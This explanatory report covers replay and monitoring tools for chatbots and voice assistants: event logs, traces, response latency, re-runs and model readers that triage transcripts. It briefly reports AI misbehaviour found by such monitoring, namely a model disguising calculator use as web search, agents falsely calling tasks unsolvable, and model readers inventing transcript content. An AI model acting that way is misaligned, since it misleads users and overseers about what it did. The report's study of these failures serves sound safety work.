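# Replay and monitoring tools for deployed chatbots and voice assistants: timing, transcripts and safety labels

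## What a replay tool shows and who uses it

Companies that run chatbots and voice assistants keep records of users' conversations. A replay tool lets a person follow one of these conversations by showing the words in order, the length of each pause, any labels that automatic checks attached, and the audio if the conversation was spoken. Monitoring tools process the same records in bulk. They count slow replies, abandoned conversations or messages on risky topics to help staff choose which of many thousands of conversations to open. Engineers use both kinds of tool to find faults, but safety teams, courts and researchers now want the records for other purposes.

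### A dashboard from 2020

One example is the browser dashboard that Stanford's team used to read conversations with Chirpy Cardinal, its entry in the 2019 Alexa Prize competition. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes the bot and, in an appendix, the dashboard. During the competition, Alexa users in the United States could say a phrase such as "let's chat", and Amazon would connect them at random to one of the competing bots and ask them for a rating at the end.

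The dashboard's landing page showed rating statistics by date and code version. From there, team members could filter conversations by length, rating, topic or the parts of the bot that had supplied the replies. Opening a conversation showed its utterances in order, on a white background if the delay on that turn was normal and an orange one if it was slow. Tags next to each utterance showed the annotations from the bot's language-analysis modules, and a pane on the right showed the software's logs for the turn. Every turn had its own link, which the team found very useful when discussing or filing a fault. The dashboard could also rerun the whole conversation through the current version of the bot, so programmers could check whether a code change had fixed a fault. Separate tabs listed errors and delays by severity, and the team reports that it was more likely to fix them quickly because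 they were so easy to see.

The bot handled only text. Amazon's speech recognition service transcribed each utterance and sent it to the bot in lowercase, without punctuation. Commercial suppliers such as LiveKit, which sells software for running voice assistants, now offer most of the dashboard's elements with synchronised sound.

### What the system stores

A turn is one uninterrupted contribution by the user or the assistant. Google Cloud's *Conversation history*, which businesses use to browse their customers' conversations with a bot, instead counts a user's message and the reply to it as one turn, so its limit of 500 turns per conversation allows about 1,000 contributions. A session is one continuous conversation, from connection to disconnection. Half of Chirpy Cardinal's sessions ended within 2 minutes 16 seconds, and one in ten lasted more than 12 minutes.

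The transcript is the written record of what the user and the assistant said. The event log is the time-stamped list of everything the system recorded, including interruptions, errors and tool calls (requests from the assistant's software to another program, such as a calendar or a database). Researchers use these words loosely. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and others, uses "log" for any record that the use of an AI system generates, and includes tool calls in the transcript. That suits the guide's main example, AI agents working on test tasks, because they do much of their work through tool calls. For a conversation with a person, the narrower definitions are more useful because they separate what the user could hear from what only the company could see.

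Suppose that someone asks a pharmacy's voice assistant about a double dose. A few seconds of the event log might look like this (the example is invented):

| Time | Event | Stored detail |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07.310 | User stops speaking | "i took the white tablets twice today is that ok" |
| 14:02:07.350 | Safety flag | Medication, score 0.71, on the user's turn |
| 14:02:07.900 | Tool call | Prescription lookup; failed after 3.000 seconds |
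| 14:02:11.460 | Assistant starts speaking | Prepared reply: "That is usually fine, but not with blood thinners. Do you take any?" |
| 14:02:12.610 | User interrupts | Reply stops after "That is usually fine" |

The transcript of this exchange could contain only the user's question and the reply "That is usually fine". The event log adds the response gap, which is the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the assistant's. Here it was 4.15 seconds, and a failed lookup took three of them. The log also shows that the user never heard a warning that the assistant had ready. The tool's designers have to decide which version of the reply goes into the transcript. LiveKit keeps only the words that played before the interruption, which is the right choice for checking what the user heard but leaves out the rest of what the model had written.

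A trace goes a level deeper, recording the processing steps behind one response, each with its start, end, input and output. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains a widely used format for these records, which LiveKit uses to export its own traces. Each step, called a span, carries an identifier for the whole trace and, unless it is the outermost span, the identifier of the span that contains it. A program can use these identifiers to rebuild the nesting. For the pharmacy assistant, the span for the whole response contains the speech recognition, the language model's work and the speech synthesis, with the failed lookup in its place among them. Spans record steps that have a duration, and time-stamped events inside them record things that happen at one moment, such as an interruption.

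All of this depends on correct times. OpenTelemetry's explanation opens with three sample spans. One of them, a greeting, ends at 22:52:58, four hours after the end of the step that contains it, evidently because someone mistyped the hour. A human reader can see what happened, but a dashboard would show the greeting as lasting four hours.

A safety flag is a label or score that marks a risky topic or behaviour in a message or conversation. Chirpy Cardinal ran two simple forerunners of such flags on every turn. One module checked the user's words against a list of offensive phrases, and another used a statistical classifier to catch requests for advice the bot was not allowed to give, such as medical or legal advice. Both were meant to steer the bot's next reply, but if the system stores their output with the message, the same checks can also alert a person to the conversation later. Many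 flags on review screens are unrelated to safety. Google Cloud's tool, for example, flags conversations that went to a human agent, that the customer abandoned, or that received a thumbs up or thumbs down.

### Playback and re-run

"Replay" can mean playback or a re-run. Playback shows a recorded conversation as it happened, without running the model. A re-run sends the recorded user messages through a model again to see how it responds now. Future AGI's *Voice Replay*, a commercial tool for developers of voice assistants, combines the two. The developer re-runs a recorded call on a changed assistant, then plays the old and new recordings and compares their transcripts side by side.

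Only playback is evidence of what happened to the user. A re-run is a kind of experiment in which the user's recorded replies stay the same whatever the new assistant says. For example, if the old assistant asked which city the caller lived in and the caller said "Leeds", a new assistant that asks for a date instead will still receive "Leeds", and the rest of the conversation will be unrealistic.

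OpenAI avoids the problem by re-running one reply at a time. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company cuts off recorded ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and has a newer model write the next reply. Automatic graders then estimate how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the company compares these forecasts with real traffic after the model's release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, after software had removed identifying details. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to help in deciding on a release.

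The worst forecast for the model GPT-5.4 was much further off. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool to do sums but presents this as a web search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and an actual rate of 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the software around the model in the re-run and in real use. They also acknowledge that a single new reply may miss how user and model adapt to each other over several turns, although simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in their early experiments. A re-run can therefore give useful information about rates across a million conversations even if it is poor evidence about any single conversation.

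### Four kinds of reader

An engineer opens the pharmacy log to find out which component failed. The third line shows that it was the lookup, which the engineer can repair without thinking much about the tablets. Stanford's dashboard, with its colours for delay and tabs for errors, served engineers first.

A quality reviewer checks whether the user got what they came for. The user in the pharmacy case did not. They waited four seconds, heard four words and interrupted. The Stanford team gave this job to a "UX officer", who had to monitor the week's conversations, find problems and report to the weekly meeting. The post changed hands every week so that everyone on the team regularly saw the bot with real users. Google Cloud's manual suggests a more mechanical routine. The reviewer filters for conversations that ended with a human agent, reads some of them and looks for a pattern, such as the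 bot repeatedly failing, at the same point in the script, to recognise what the customer wanted. The likely cause is then a missing or misplaced route in the script, which is the engineer's job to fix, so it makes sense for the reviewer and the engineer to use the same screen.

A safety investigator looks at whether someone is in danger or whether the model did harm. The failed lookup matters less here than the fact that a person who had taken a double dose heard only "That is usually fine." OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a combination of automated detection and human review, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people. OpenAI's criteria allow for users who never state the target, means and timing of the violence they are planning. An investigator who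 applies such criteria has to read the messages around the flagged one, because the flagged message alone may contain very little information.

The outsider is a court, a regulator or a researcher who has no access to the company's systems and wants to know what happened and whether anyone can prove it. Sometimes the user's own copy is enough. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* counts a dozen court cases over two years in which the public record cited chatbot transcripts, many of them found by searching the user's device. But a user's copy would normally contain the words without the event log, so in the pharmacy case it would not show the warning that the assistant had ready.

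For anything more, outsiders depend on what the company has kept and agrees, or is forced, to hand over. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI over copyright and asked for a large sample of ChatGPT conversations. According to *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, where names and other identifying details had been removed. The judge calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January, a week before the period for gathering evidence ended. The newspapers also allege that OpenAI had replaced more than a million of the sample's 20 million conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 after a processing error. They say the replacements left too few conversations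 in which ChatGPT had fetched material from the web, the kind that mattered most to them.

The allegations come from one side's filing. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who called them "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case. The judge's complaint about the redactions appears in a hearing transcript, but the claims about OpenAI's motives rest on the newspapers' word alone. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports a court order in March for a further 88 million logs.

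Even a complete log can lack context that an outsider needs. Dubois and colleagues advise anyone who analyses chatbot conversations to find out whether the users knew they were being recorded, which instructions and safety filters applied to the model, and how much of the earlier conversation it had access to at each turn. The five lines from the pharmacy include none of this information.

Because these readers want different things from the same record, people may disagree about what a tool should provide first. One view is that reviewers need the whole conversation played back on a single timeline, with the words, sound, pauses and system events in step. Another is that, because there are so many sessions, model readers (language models that search, label or summarise transcripts) should go through them first and pass a small share to people. A third is that every message should carry stored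 risk labels from the start, so that an investigator can find a dangerous exchange without reading all the harmless ones. A fourth view, opposed to the other three, is that companies should keep fewer records, redact them early and let very few people read them, because a record that helps a reviewer can also expose the user.

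## The case for playing a conversation back on a single timeline

A transcript of a conversation with a voice assistant can have every word right and still miss a long silence or an interruption when the user paused for breath. Engineers therefore want the audio, the words and the processing steps on one timeline, so that a reviewer can hear the moment when a conversation went wrong and see what each component was doing at that point.

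People are used to very quick replies. In human conversation, the most common gap between speakers is about 200 milliseconds, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, although finding a word and preparing to say it takes more than 600 milliseconds. Listeners can reply this quickly because they plan their reply while the other person is still talking. An assistant that starts composing only after the user's turn ends is bound to be slower.

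Users tolerate only a little delay. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had people talk freely with nine characters in virtual reality, which replied after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. Ratings worsened with delay, and participants found it harder to tolerate beyond 4 seconds. When a character filled the wait with a thoughtful gesture and a "Hmm, let's see...", participants felt that it responded sooner. A loading icon with a sound made no significant difference. The characters had faces and hands, so the numbers may not apply to phone calls. The paper also cites earlier work in which onlookers were more forgiving of slow replies in support chats, as long as the replies fitted what the other person had said. Reviewers are onlookers too, so they may be similarly forgiving, and those who only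 read the transcript don't experience the delay at all.

Turning any of these numbers into a fixed alarm would be a mistake, because a pause that sounds like a fault to one user may be normal and polite to another. *Human turn-taking development* cites a study of 24 languages in which the average gap was 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces*, on conversations in the Australian language Garrwa, cites an average of 0.75 seconds between question and answer, from a small sample of 62 pairs. About half of all silences in those conversations lasted more than 0.9 seconds.

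### From the microphone to the loudspeaker

Most voice assistants pass each turn through a chain of separate components, and every component should leave at least one timestamp.

The user's device captures the sound and sends it to a server, where software may remove background noise. A voice activity detector, a program that separates speech from silence, records when the user started and stopped speaking. The stop time is always worked out afterwards, because the detector must detect some silence before it can register that speech has ended. The software then sets the stop time to when the silence began. Audio processing adds a further delay. Agora's *Retrieve conversation history*, the manual for a commercial voice platform, lists this delay as a separate field for the user's speech, presumably so that developers can correct for it when they align a transcript with a recording.

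End-of-turn detection is the task of determining whether the user has finished speaking or only paused. Simple detectors wait for a fixed length of silence, while more elaborate ones also use the words or intonation. The timestamp to keep is the time when the detector fires. *TurnBench* (2026), a benchmark of 14 systems, reports that the strongest caught only 84.5% of turn endings, with a median delay of 368 milliseconds.

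Speech recognition usually runs while the user is still talking, so the useful timestamp is that of the final transcript. The transcript may come before the end-of-turn decision, if the detector needs the words, or slightly after it.

The assistant's software then sends the language model the transcript, the earlier conversation and the assistant's instructions. The log needs the times of the request and the first token (a word or part of a word), along with the start and end times of every tool call. Speech synthesis can begin once it has a few words, so the log should record when the first piece of audio is produced, not when the whole reply is finished. The last entries should record when playback of the assistant's voice started, when it stopped, and whether it stopped because the user interrupted.

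LiveKit stores most of this with each message, largely as durations. A user's message includes the times from the end of speech to the transcript and to the end-of-turn decision. An assistant's message includes the wait for the first token, the wait for the first synthesised audio, the delay before playback and the whole response gap. The end-of-turn delay already includes any transcription delay, so a reviewer who adds the two counts the same time twice. The playback delay is close to zero unless an animated avatar on another machine plays the sound, which suggests that it excludes the time the audio takes to reach the user's loudspeaker. A user on a poor mobile connection may therefore have waited longer than any figure in the record.

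### Two turns on one clock

Suppose that a user asks an assistant a question and stops speaking 12.40 seconds into the session. The (invented) timeline continues like this:

| Time (s) | Event | Time since previous event (s) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.40 | User stops speaking | | |
| 12.95 | Detector registers the end of the turn | 0.55 | 35% |
| 13.05 | Speech recognition finishes | 0.10 | 6% |
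| 13.60 | Language model produces its first word | 0.55 | 35% |
| 13.85 | Speech synthesis produces its first audio | 0.25 | 16% |
| 13.95 | Playback starts | 0.10 | 6% |

The response gap is 13.95 − 12.40 = 1.55 seconds. (The shares add up to 98% because of rounding.) Making the language model twice as fast would save less than 0.3 seconds. The wait for the end of the turn takes just as long as the model does, and shortening it may only require changing a setting.

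The shares also depend on where the engineer starts counting. The table lists 0.10 seconds for speech recognition because only that much of its work came after the detector fired, but the transcript arrived 0.65 seconds after the user stopped speaking. LiveKit warns that stages overlap, so the coloured segments in its charts do not add up to the total beside them. This is a good reason to store the time of each event and not just the durations, since anyone can then calculate durations in whichever way suits the question.

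Hugging Face's *The Voice Agent Latency Playbook* reports measurements much like those in the example, taken from 23 turns without tool calls. The median delay was 554 milliseconds for end-of-turn detection, 566 for the model's first token and 243 for the first audio, and the median wait for the user was 1,392. The detection delay was just above the software's default minimum of half a second, so a default setting accounted for over a third of a typical wait. On slow turns, the model was the main cause of delay, taking 2,246 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, compared with 858 for detection. The sample is tiny, but it shows why an engineer wants the breakdown for the particular turn that a user complained about. The component that delayed that turn may not be the one that usually causes delays.

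A developer's question on LiveKit's community forum, *High end-to-end latency*, shows how hard it is to diagnose a delay without such a breakdown. Speech recognition, the language model and speech synthesis together took less than a second, but the reply came after three or four seconds. Someone suggested checking the end-of-turn settings, which make the software wait either 0.5 or 3 seconds. That explanation is plausible, and a timeline would make it easy to check, because a three-second wait would appear as a blank stretch before the model received its request.

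A chain of components can respond much faster than this. *HiThink Turn* (2026) builds a chain around a new turn-taking module and reports a mean response time of 0.625 seconds on a benchmark.

In the next turn of the invented session, the user pauses for thought from 19.60 to 20.20 seconds, then goes on talking until 20.80. The detector mistakes the first half-second of the pause for the end of the turn and fires at 20.10, and the assistant starts speaking at 20.60. The response gap is 20.60 − 20.80 = −0.20 seconds, but if the software calculates it from the assumed stop time, it will store 20.60 − 19.60 = 1.00 second. On a dashboard, that looks better than the previous turn. Playing the user's audio on the same clock as the assistant's would show that the assistant had talked over the user.

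Averaging response times can mislead even when each one is correct. The mean of 1.55 and −0.20 seconds is 0.675 seconds, which looks respectable even though the assistant first replied slowly and then interrupted the user. Missing replies cause a similar problem. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), another benchmark, leaves replies that come too late or not at all out of its average response time and separately reports the share of turns that the model took up. LiveKit's chart of how long users wait for an assistant to join a call instead counts a failed attempt as the slowest possible one, which can appear as 30 seconds. Both choices are defensible, but someone who looks at only one number has to know how it treats failures.

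A negative gap is not always a fault either. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* quotes the classic finding that most changes of speaker involve no gap, a slight gap or a slight overlap. An assistant that says "Yes, of course" 0.2 seconds early behaves much as a person would. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, argue that the right timing depends on what the speaker intends. They scored the timing of replies in 9,728 episodes from recordings of two-person conversations. Scores from their method, which takes intent into account, correlated with human judgements at 0.81, compared with 0.46 for the usual fixed time windows. If this result holds outside their data, a rule that flags every overlap will produce many false alarms, and someone will have to listen to the flagged turns.

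Listening helps just as much when the user talks over the assistant. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes a benchmark that distinguishes four cases: the user interrupts, the user makes a listening noise such as "mm-hm", a third person talks to the user, or there is speech in the background. Only an interruption clearly calls for the assistant to stop. The benchmark measures stop latency, the time from the start of the overlap until the assistant falls silent. Calculating it from an event log requires both times, but the pharmacy log in the previous section has only one, on its "User interrupts" line. A reviewer also couldn't tell from that line whether the user had interrupted or merely coughed.

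### Speech without stages, and text

Some newer models take in and produce sound without a transcript in between, and full-duplex models can also listen while they talk. An engineer working with these models loses most of the rows in the table above. *TurnBench* notes that full-duplex models handle turn-taking implicitly and don't expose their decisions, so there is no detection time to log.

According to LiveKit's manual, the fields for the first token and the first synthesised audio stay empty with a speech-to-speech model. If the model's supplier also handles end-of-turn detection on its own servers, LiveKit records no end-of-turn figures. The transcript may be incomplete or may arrive after the assistant has already answered. LiveKit still reports the time to the first audio, but this figure can be negative, and LiveKit also uses −1 to mean that the model produced no audio. A dashboard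 that treats −1 as a time would count those failures as extremely fast replies.

Someone with a synchronised recording of both voices can still measure a 1.55-second gap, but cannot tell how much of it each component caused. Keeping the audio is therefore more important for these systems, and traces are less useful.

In text chat, the nearest equivalent of the response gap is the time to the first word. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names, includes a "time to first chunk", which runs from when a program sends its request to the model until it receives the first piece of the answer. The user's wait can be longer, because the company's software may search for documents or run a safety check before it sends the request, and the first piece it receives may be hidden reasoning that never reaches the screen. A chat log should therefore also include the times when the user pressed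 "send" and when the first visible word appeared.

Timing matters less in text chat than in speech. Studies reviewed by Maslych and colleagues found that users of text chatbots preferred a short delay to a long one or none, because it seemed more realistic, and that satisfaction with web applications dropped significantly when a response took more than 12 seconds. For most text conversations, a timestamp beside each message would give a reviewer nearly all the information that a moving playback could.

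### What the products record

LiveKit introduced its synchronised view in November 2025. Dotolo and Schell (2025), in *Streamline troubleshooting with Agent Observability*, describe a transcript with audio, a trace of each turn and a list of log messages, which all follow the same playback position. Their example is an imaginary drive-through assistant that cuts customers off and feels sluggish. The engineer plays the call and hears the assistant interrupt. The trace shows that end-of-turn detection fired before the customer had finished, and that the language model was slow on several turns. The logs contain warnings that the menu service was slow and that requests to it sometimes had to be retried. Dotolo and Schell conclude that the detector is too aggressive, that the menu service causes the delay, and that the model is working properly.

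The first conclusion is convincing because the engineer can hear the fault and see the premature detection at the same moment, but the others are less so. The trace in the example shows the model slowing down, and the menu service is blamed because its warnings appeared around the same time. The model's time may have included waiting for the menu, but a timeline alone shows only that two events coincided.

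LiveKit's current manual describes a more developed version. Clicking a slow turn in a chart moves the playback to that turn. An administrator can download a session's trace, logs, timing figures, transcript and sound as separate files, with the user and assistant recorded on separate channels. Separate channels make it easier to tell overlapping words apart, such as those at 20.60 seconds. ashr's *Voice Observability*, which documents a competing tool, describes a recording that mixes both voices into one channel. ashr measures the response gap on a monotonic clock, which only counts forwards, so the result stays correct if the computer adjusts its time of day during a turn.

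LiveKit's recording also differs from what the user heard and said. If noise cancellation is on, the recording contains the user's voice with the noise removed. That is the right version for understanding why the recogniser misheard a word, but it leaves out sounds that could explain the user's behaviour, such as a crying baby that made them hurry. The recording also omits background audio that the assistant plays, such as hold music, so a reviewer might hear silence where the user heard a tune. Traces and logs arrive during the session, but the transcript and audio arrive only after it ends. *Debug voice agents in real time with Agent Console* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a separate LiveKit tool for live sessions, which shows waveforms, events and delays as they occur and lets a developer join a conversation as a "hidden participant".

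Agora takes a more piecemeal approach. When a session ends, it can send the customer's server a history with the sender and content of each message. If the customer has connected a custom language model, the history can also give the start and end times of each stretch of speech in milliseconds. The assistant's end time marks when playback finished or the user interrupted it, but doesn't show which. Figures on slow or incomplete turns come in a separate message, and Agora advises developers to combine its sources for a complete investigation. The history holds 32 items by default, so at one item per message, a conversation of more than 16 exchanges would exceed the limit unless the developer had raised it beforehand.

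The list of events in Hume AI's *Chat History* is closer to what this report calls an event log. It includes the assistant's instructions, the start of the user's recording, messages from both sides (with emotion scores for the user's), interruptions by the user, tool calls and their results, and each time the client software paused or resumed the assistant. If a user disconnects and comes back, Hume stores two "chats" and links them in a group. According to Hume AI's *Audio Reconstruction*, the service can later stitch the audio snippets from both sides of a chat into one file on request, but it cannot join the chats of a group into a single file. Hume does not explain whether the stitched file preserves the original silences and overlaps. If it does not, the file records the words but cannot be used to measure a response gap.

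Twilio, which connects phone calls to assistants, shows the customer's speech in green and the assistant's in blue, and plays the call from wherever the reviewer clicks. It counts the application's share of the delay as ending when the model's first token arrives. In the example above, that token arrived at 13.60 seconds, 0.35 seconds before the user heard anything.

These suppliers' accounts of their own products are reasonable evidence of what the products record, but they include no measurements of whether the products help reviewers find more faults or find them sooner. Independent evidence is limited and comes from job interview practice. In *Conversate* (Daryanto, Ding and colleagues, 2025), 19 people practised with a tool that uses a model to mark moments worth reviewing on the playback bar. Participants said the marks made reviewing less of a burden. But they were reviewing their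 own interviews, and the study examined their impressions, so it offers little guidance on how well someone would review a queue of strangers' calls.

Since each supplier names its fields differently, engineers would benefit from a common vocabulary. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines one for calls to language models. It has fields for the model requested and the model that answered, the settings, the messages, the tool calls and the reason the model stopped. The conventions are still marked "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* announces their move to their own repository. TrueFoundry, a vendor, advises customers to adopt them but track the version. For voice, they cover only the middle of the chain. The standard operations include chat, document retrieval and running a tool, but not speech recognition, end-of-turn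 detection or speech synthesis. In the worked example, the conventions would standardise the model's 0.55 seconds and leave the remaining second to each supplier's own names.

### Finding a cause with a re-run

An engineer can find out whether the menu service or the model slowed down the drive-through assistant by re-running the turn and changing one thing at a time. That could be the user's message, the assistant's instructions, the model version, or a setting such as the length of silence that ends a turn.

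The engineer can use the premature detection at 20.10 seconds to test a longer pause limit. The user paused for 0.60 seconds, and the detector fired after 0.50. If the engineer feeds the recorded audio to the same detector with the limit raised to 0.70 seconds, it should wait until the user has finished. But the longer limit would apply to every turn. In the first turn, it would lengthen the gap from 1.55 seconds to about 1.75. With a few hundred recorded turns, the engineer could count how many interruptions each setting prevents and measure how much waiting it adds, without testing on live users.

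This works because the user's speech up to that point does not depend on the new setting. After that point, the recorded words may no longer fit the conversation, as in the Leeds example. The recording must also contain what the component under test received. LiveKit's audio is captured after noise cancellation, so it is suitable for testing the detector but not a new noise filter.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how the content of a conversation affects a chatbot's replies by replaying conversations from a chosen point. They had a language model play users with mental health problems and talk to nine chatbots, while a second model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. They then found the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 and had the chatbot respond again to both the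 preceding user message and a calmer version of it. The replies to the calmer version were much less concerning. In another experiment, they replaced the chatbot's own bad reply with a safer one and continued the conversation. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower than in a branch that continued from the original reply.

They compared each changed branch with a newly generated continuation of the unchanged conversation, rather than with the chatbot's original reply. This comparison is worth copying. They had picked the original replies for being bad, and since a chatbot's answers vary at random, a second attempt would on average have been milder even if nothing had changed. An engineer who edits the instructions, re-runs the worst conversation of the week and gets a better reply might have seen the same improvement without the edit.

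Random variation also makes faults hard to reproduce. Language models usually pick each word at random, with likelier words picked more often. If a fault appears in one reply out of 20, the chance that 20 re-runs all miss it is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. An engineer would need 59 re-runs to bring that chance below 5%. Some models accept a seed, a number that sets the starting point for the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to give the same result.

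The model may have changed since the conversation took place. A program can request a model by a general name and receive an answer from a particular version, which is why OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the requested model and the one that responded. If the supplier has since withdrawn that version, an engineer can test its successor but cannot reproduce the original reply.

A re-run can also differ from the original conversation because the data has changed. The restaurant's menu may be different today, and a lookup that took three seconds on a busy evening may take a tenth of a second on a quiet morning, so the re-run would not reproduce the delay. If tool calls are live, the re-run can even send a real order to the kitchen. Feeding the model the recorded results is safer, but this fails as soon as the new version tries to look up something that the old one did not. A re-run may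 also lack parts of the original setup. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that they tested the bare models, without the instructions, safety software and memory of earlier conversations that a consumer product may add.

A company that wants to re-run its conversations has to save much more than the transcript. It needs the exact messages in the order the model received them, the instructions and tool definitions, the version of the model that answered, the model's settings and any random seed, the results of tool calls and searches, and the version of the assistant's own software. For voice, it also needs the user's audio and the settings of the other components. The supplier VideoSDK stores the models and tools of each session for this purpose.

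OpenTelemetry has fields for most of the items on the language model's side, but by default its software should not record instructions, messages or replies, because they are bulky and often sensitive. For live products with sensitive data, the suggested approach is to store the content separately, with its own access rules, and put only a reference in the trace. LiveKit's recording was also off by default at launch. The company deletes session data after 30 days, so a customer that hasn't downloaded a copy can't play back or re-run the conversation if a complaint arrives in the sixth week.

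## The case for letting AI models read the transcripts first

A timeline helps a reviewer examine a conversation, but a company with a million conversations a week first has to find the ones that need review. Supporters of using AI models for this argue that people cannot find them by reading alone, however good the playback is. A language model can read every transcript, label the ones that match a description and point to the relevant passages. People then check those passages, where their judgement makes the most difference.

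Waiting for users to complain is a poor substitute for having a model read the transcripts. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a model read 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model judged that 62,557 of them had gone wrong in some way. In 79% of these failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, and only 12% of the failures were plainly visible.

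The 79% figure depends on what counts as a failure. The most common type was "the walkaway", where the conversation ends abruptly, and 63% of the conversations had only one message from the user. Someone who got a good answer may also leave without replying. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. At that rate, a company that relies on complaints would still miss half its failures.

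### What random reading can find

Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and a reviewer reads 1,000 conversations chosen at random. Each has a 0.999 chance of being free of the failure. The chance that none of them contains it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the reviewer has a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000 conversations.

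A reviewer who finds no failures in a sample of 1,000 conversations can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a sample of that size would contain no failures about 5% of the time, and a million conversations would contain about 3,000 failures.

Reading transcripts by hand is also slow. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that human reviewers got through 10 to 15 conversations in a six-hour day. At that pace, a sample of 1,000 would take between 67 and 100 working days. These reviewers were unusually thorough, since they compared each conversation with an ideal version and traced the effects of every speech recognition error. But even at two minutes per conversation, reading a million would take more than 33,000 hours.

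Unlike a search, reading a random sample doesn't require the reviewer to know in advance what to look for, and it gives a fair estimate of the share of bad conversations in the whole collection.

### From a worry to a list of passages

Dubois and colleagues describe a method for using AI models to read transcripts, and the method also suits chatbots. For example, the pharmacy from the first section might want to know how often its assistant reassures people about a double dose before asking which other medicines they take.

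The team first filters the conversations by metadata, such as date, language, length or the tools the assistant called. Keeping only conversations with a prescription lookup would save money, but it would exclude every case where the assistant should have looked up the prescription and didn't.

Next, someone reads a few dozen of the remaining conversations. Dubois and colleagues warn that people are tempted to skip this step. They suggest choosing conversations of different lengths, adding more of the rare but serious kinds, and sometimes reading only the five turns on either side of an interesting moment.

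The team can then write a rubric, which defines each label and gives examples of what does and doesn't belong under it. The pharmacy's labels might be "reassured first", "asked first", "declined to advise" and "other", with the last for cases the team did not foresee. A keyword search would be cheaper but cruder. When Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals with "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they missed refusals that used different words.

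The model reader applies the rubric to each transcript. It should explain its reasoning before giving a label and cite the supporting lines, because models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. They also sometimes continue the task in the transcript, so the pharmacy's reader might start giving advice about the tablets. Splitting long transcripts helps because models tend to overlook material in the middle, but a split can separate a reassurance from the question that followed it.

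A person or another model then groups the hits by likely cause, which requires the event log as well as the transcript. The pharmacy assistant's reply looks like careless advice in the transcript alone, but the log records a warning that the user didn't hear, which suggests that reordering the reply may fix the problem.

Finally, people label a sample of conversations without seeing the model's labels, compare the two sets of labels and revise the rubric. The sample should include conversations that the model did not flag. If the team switches models, it has to repeat the check.

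Dubois and colleagues tried the method on refusals by AI agents. While checking, they noticed that some agents abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, so they widened their definition of an indirect refusal. They report an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether a refusal had occurred in 400 transcripts. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that are flagged), and its maximum is 1. The result is less impressive than it looks, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise and one researcher supplied the correct answers. The guide also names GPT-5 as the model under test but gives the score for Sonnet 4.

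Rare failures are harder to check. If 1,000 of a million conversations contain a failure, a model with 80% recall finds 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations, it adds 9,990 false hits, and its precision is only about 7%. The model still helps a reviewer greatly, because about seven in 100 hits are real, compared with one in 1,000 conversations chosen at random.

The 200 missed cases are more of a problem, because they are scattered among the 989,210 conversations that the reader did not flag. If a reviewer reads 1,000 of those at random, the chance of seeing at least one missed case is about 18%. Finding none is therefore very little evidence that the reader misses nothing. Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader search for loosely related conversations and labelling those by hand. This makes missed cases easier to find if the broader search caught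 them.

### Searching, mapping and reading

An early tool for exploring large collections of chats did not use an AI model to read them. *WILDVIS* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes this tool, a website for exploring WildChat and another collection of about a million chats. The site offers ten filters, including keyword, language, country, chatbot model and minimum number of turns. A keyword search took about half a second on average, compared with 19 minutes for a simple program that checked the conversations one by one.

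WildVis also draws a map on which each dot is a conversation and similar conversations lie close together. The software turns text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects the text's meaning, and then reduces that list to two coordinates. Coding, stories, emails and maths questions each occupy their own region. The map shows 1,500 conversations from each collection. If too few of those match a search, it adds more matches.

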